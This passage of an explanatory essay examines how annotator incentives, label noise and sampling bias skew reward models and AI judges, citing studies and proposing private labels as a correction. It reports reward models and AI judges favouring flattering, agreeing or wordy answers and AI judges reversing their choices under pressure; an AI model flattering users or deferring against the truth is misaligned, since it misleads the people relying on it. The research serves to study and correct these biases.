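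This suggests that many of the original labels were mistaken. But if the model used to identify the mistakes has learned to favour long answers, it will tend to reverse the labels of annotators who honestly preferred short ones.

### What reward models favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to add one of these features, changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with people's choices, using 100 pairs per feature and three human judgements per pair.

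The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their scores went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This happened more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, which people mostly liked too.

The researchers also looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models can evidently turn a mild bias in the labels into a stronger one.

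Shapira and colleagues found similar evidence for agreeable answers. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several replies then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Shapira and colleagues biased the questions, not the labels, so their experiment can't show where the reward models learned to favor agreement. But they cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

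Reward models may favour a confident tone as well, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test for it.

Strategic labelling would produce much of this. An annotator whose choices must satisfy a reviewer might well pick the long, organised, technical-sounding answer because it is easier to defend. But other causes would produce the same results. People may sincerely like lists, as they did in the test, and annotators in a hurry may pick the longer answer because length is easy to see.

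How a company samples answers can also create a preference that no annotator has. Suppose half the answers come from a more accurate model that also writes longer answers. Annotators who care only about accuracy will choose the longer answer more often than not, and the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

Random mistakes can have a similar effect. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped at random. The swaps were unrelated to length, but they made it harder for the model to learn anything subtler than length.

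The results for jargon look the most suspicious, because people disliked it in the test even though it won slightly more than half of the comparisons in the training data. But this difference could have arisen without annotators choosing jargon for reviewers and plain language for themselves, because the two groups judged different answers. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with real expertise, while the test added only jargon. Some of the collections in the training data also contain AI-generated labels, so people didn't make all the choices.

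### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign annotators to groups with different incentives and then train a reward model on each group's labels. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

Two experiments tested how pay affects annotators' work, but neither trained a reward model on the labels. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) gave 307 image annotators different instructions and offered some of them a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of a £4.50 fee. It found the bonus worth paying when the instructions also spelled out clear rules. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) varied performance-based pay for people who checked AI suggestions, and suggests that task difficulty, rather than a lack of motivation, may have limited their accuracy.

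*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although it varied information and training instead of pay. Participants first learned that a delivery vehicle on a grid lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared two routes for the vehicle, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value.

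One group also saw how many points each route had earned, and another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible decisions. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever one they saw. For most dataset sizes, reward functions learned from these two groups' choices led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned from a group that saw neither number.

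A cue on the screen can therefore affect people's labels, and through them the learned reward, even when everyone knows the true reward. A reviewer's known taste might have the same effect, though it would usually push annotators away from their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Those experiments are more relevant to deliberate steering than to fear of a reviewer.

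In the missing study, researchers could use the two reward models to score pairs of answers that differ only in length. If only the model trained under the usual stakes scored the longer answers higher, strategic labelling would be a good explanation. But annotators with nothing at stake may also make more random mistakes, and Wu's results suggest that these could strengthen a reward model's preference for length. The two effects could cancel out when the models are compared, so the researchers would have to compare the labels too.

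### Repairing the damage afterwards

One possible fix is to model each annotator separately. The developer estimates each annotator's preference for length from her choices and removes it if it looks like a habit unrelated to quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models that keep individual annotators' views can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

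This is more likely to catch strategic labels when a few annotators give all of them than when every annotator gives some. In the earlier example, the short answer's share could fall to 42% because three annotators in ten always click the longer answer. Over 100 similar pairs, those annotators would each choose the longer answer 100 times and the others about 40 times, so they would be easy to spot. But the share would also be 42% if every annotator followed the same rule on 30% of her labels. Each would then choose the longer answer about 58 times, and comparing them could not show that they privately preferred the short one.

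Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before modeling those preferences individually.

One proposal is to use consistency checks to find labels that show no sign of a real preference, and exclude them or give them less weight. This should remove some labels chosen at random, but it would give more influence to annotators who follow a fixed rule, since they pass such checks easily. Weighting labels by agreement with the majority has the same problem once enough annotators follow the rule to change the majority label.

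A better source of correction would be a small set of labels that annotators give privately, with no reviewer and no effect on their pay or record. Developers normally test a reward model on labels held back from training, but these contain the same distortion. In the example, a reward model that wrongly favours the long answer matches 58% of the ordinary test labels, while one with the sincere ranking matches 42%. On private labels, the first model would match 40% and the second 60%. About 100 private labels on such pairs would usually be enough to show which model to trust.

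The developer could also use private labels to estimate how much the ordinary ones overvalue length (0.73 points in this example) and subtract that amount from the reward. This works only if annotators believe the labels are private and still read carefully when the labels have no consequences.

They should also relabel each pair without seeing their earlier choice. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare chatbot answers and, on 200 occasions, secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. When Wu asked them to justify the choice, they failed to object 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. So an annotator who sees her old label may defend it even if it was never her real preference, and a convincing written justification is weak evidence that a label was sincere.

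Developers who already suspect a particular feature can correct for it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature loses. This lowered disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without harming performance on a general benchmark. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a user's mistake, just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. They derived the penalty in theory but did not test it.

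Both methods require the developer to decide how much people ought to like the feature. That is reasonable when the feature is agreement with a false claim. When the feature is length, the developer would be guessing unless they had some sincere labels for comparison, and too large a penalty would override annotators who honestly like detail.

### AI judges that learn from the labels

Errors in human labels can also affect the AI judges that companies use in place of annotators. A developer often calibrates a judge by trying several models or prompts and keeping the one that best matches a sample of human labels.

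Suppose one judge always picks the answer that most annotators sincerely prefer, and another always picks the longer answer. As before, in half of the pairs 60% of annotators prefer the short answer, and in the other half 60% prefer the long one.

| Human labels used for calibration | Agreement with the sincere-majority judge | Agreement with the length judge |
|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 60% | 50% |
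| 30% "choose the longer" | 57% | 65% |

The developer would choose the first judge if the labels were sincere, but with the distorted labels would choose the judge that only measures length, believing it to be more accurate.

This judge would make the distortion worse. The annotators chose the long answer 58% of the time in pairs where most of them preferred the short one, but the judge chooses it every time. The judge's labels therefore give a reward model no information about the annotators' disagreement.

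Developers can estimate a judge's average error by comparing it with a small sample of human labels, then correct its other labels. This pulls the judge's labels towards the human ones, so if annotators chose theirs to please reviewers, it can introduce a bias that the judge didn't have. Private labels would be a safer standard here too.

AI judges also have biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, that chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Wu tested 13 models by telling each one, after it had chosen, that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Replacing annotators with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the problem of deference, and an annotator's opinion could sway the result if it appears in the judge's prompt.

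Large errors in AI-labelled data can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.
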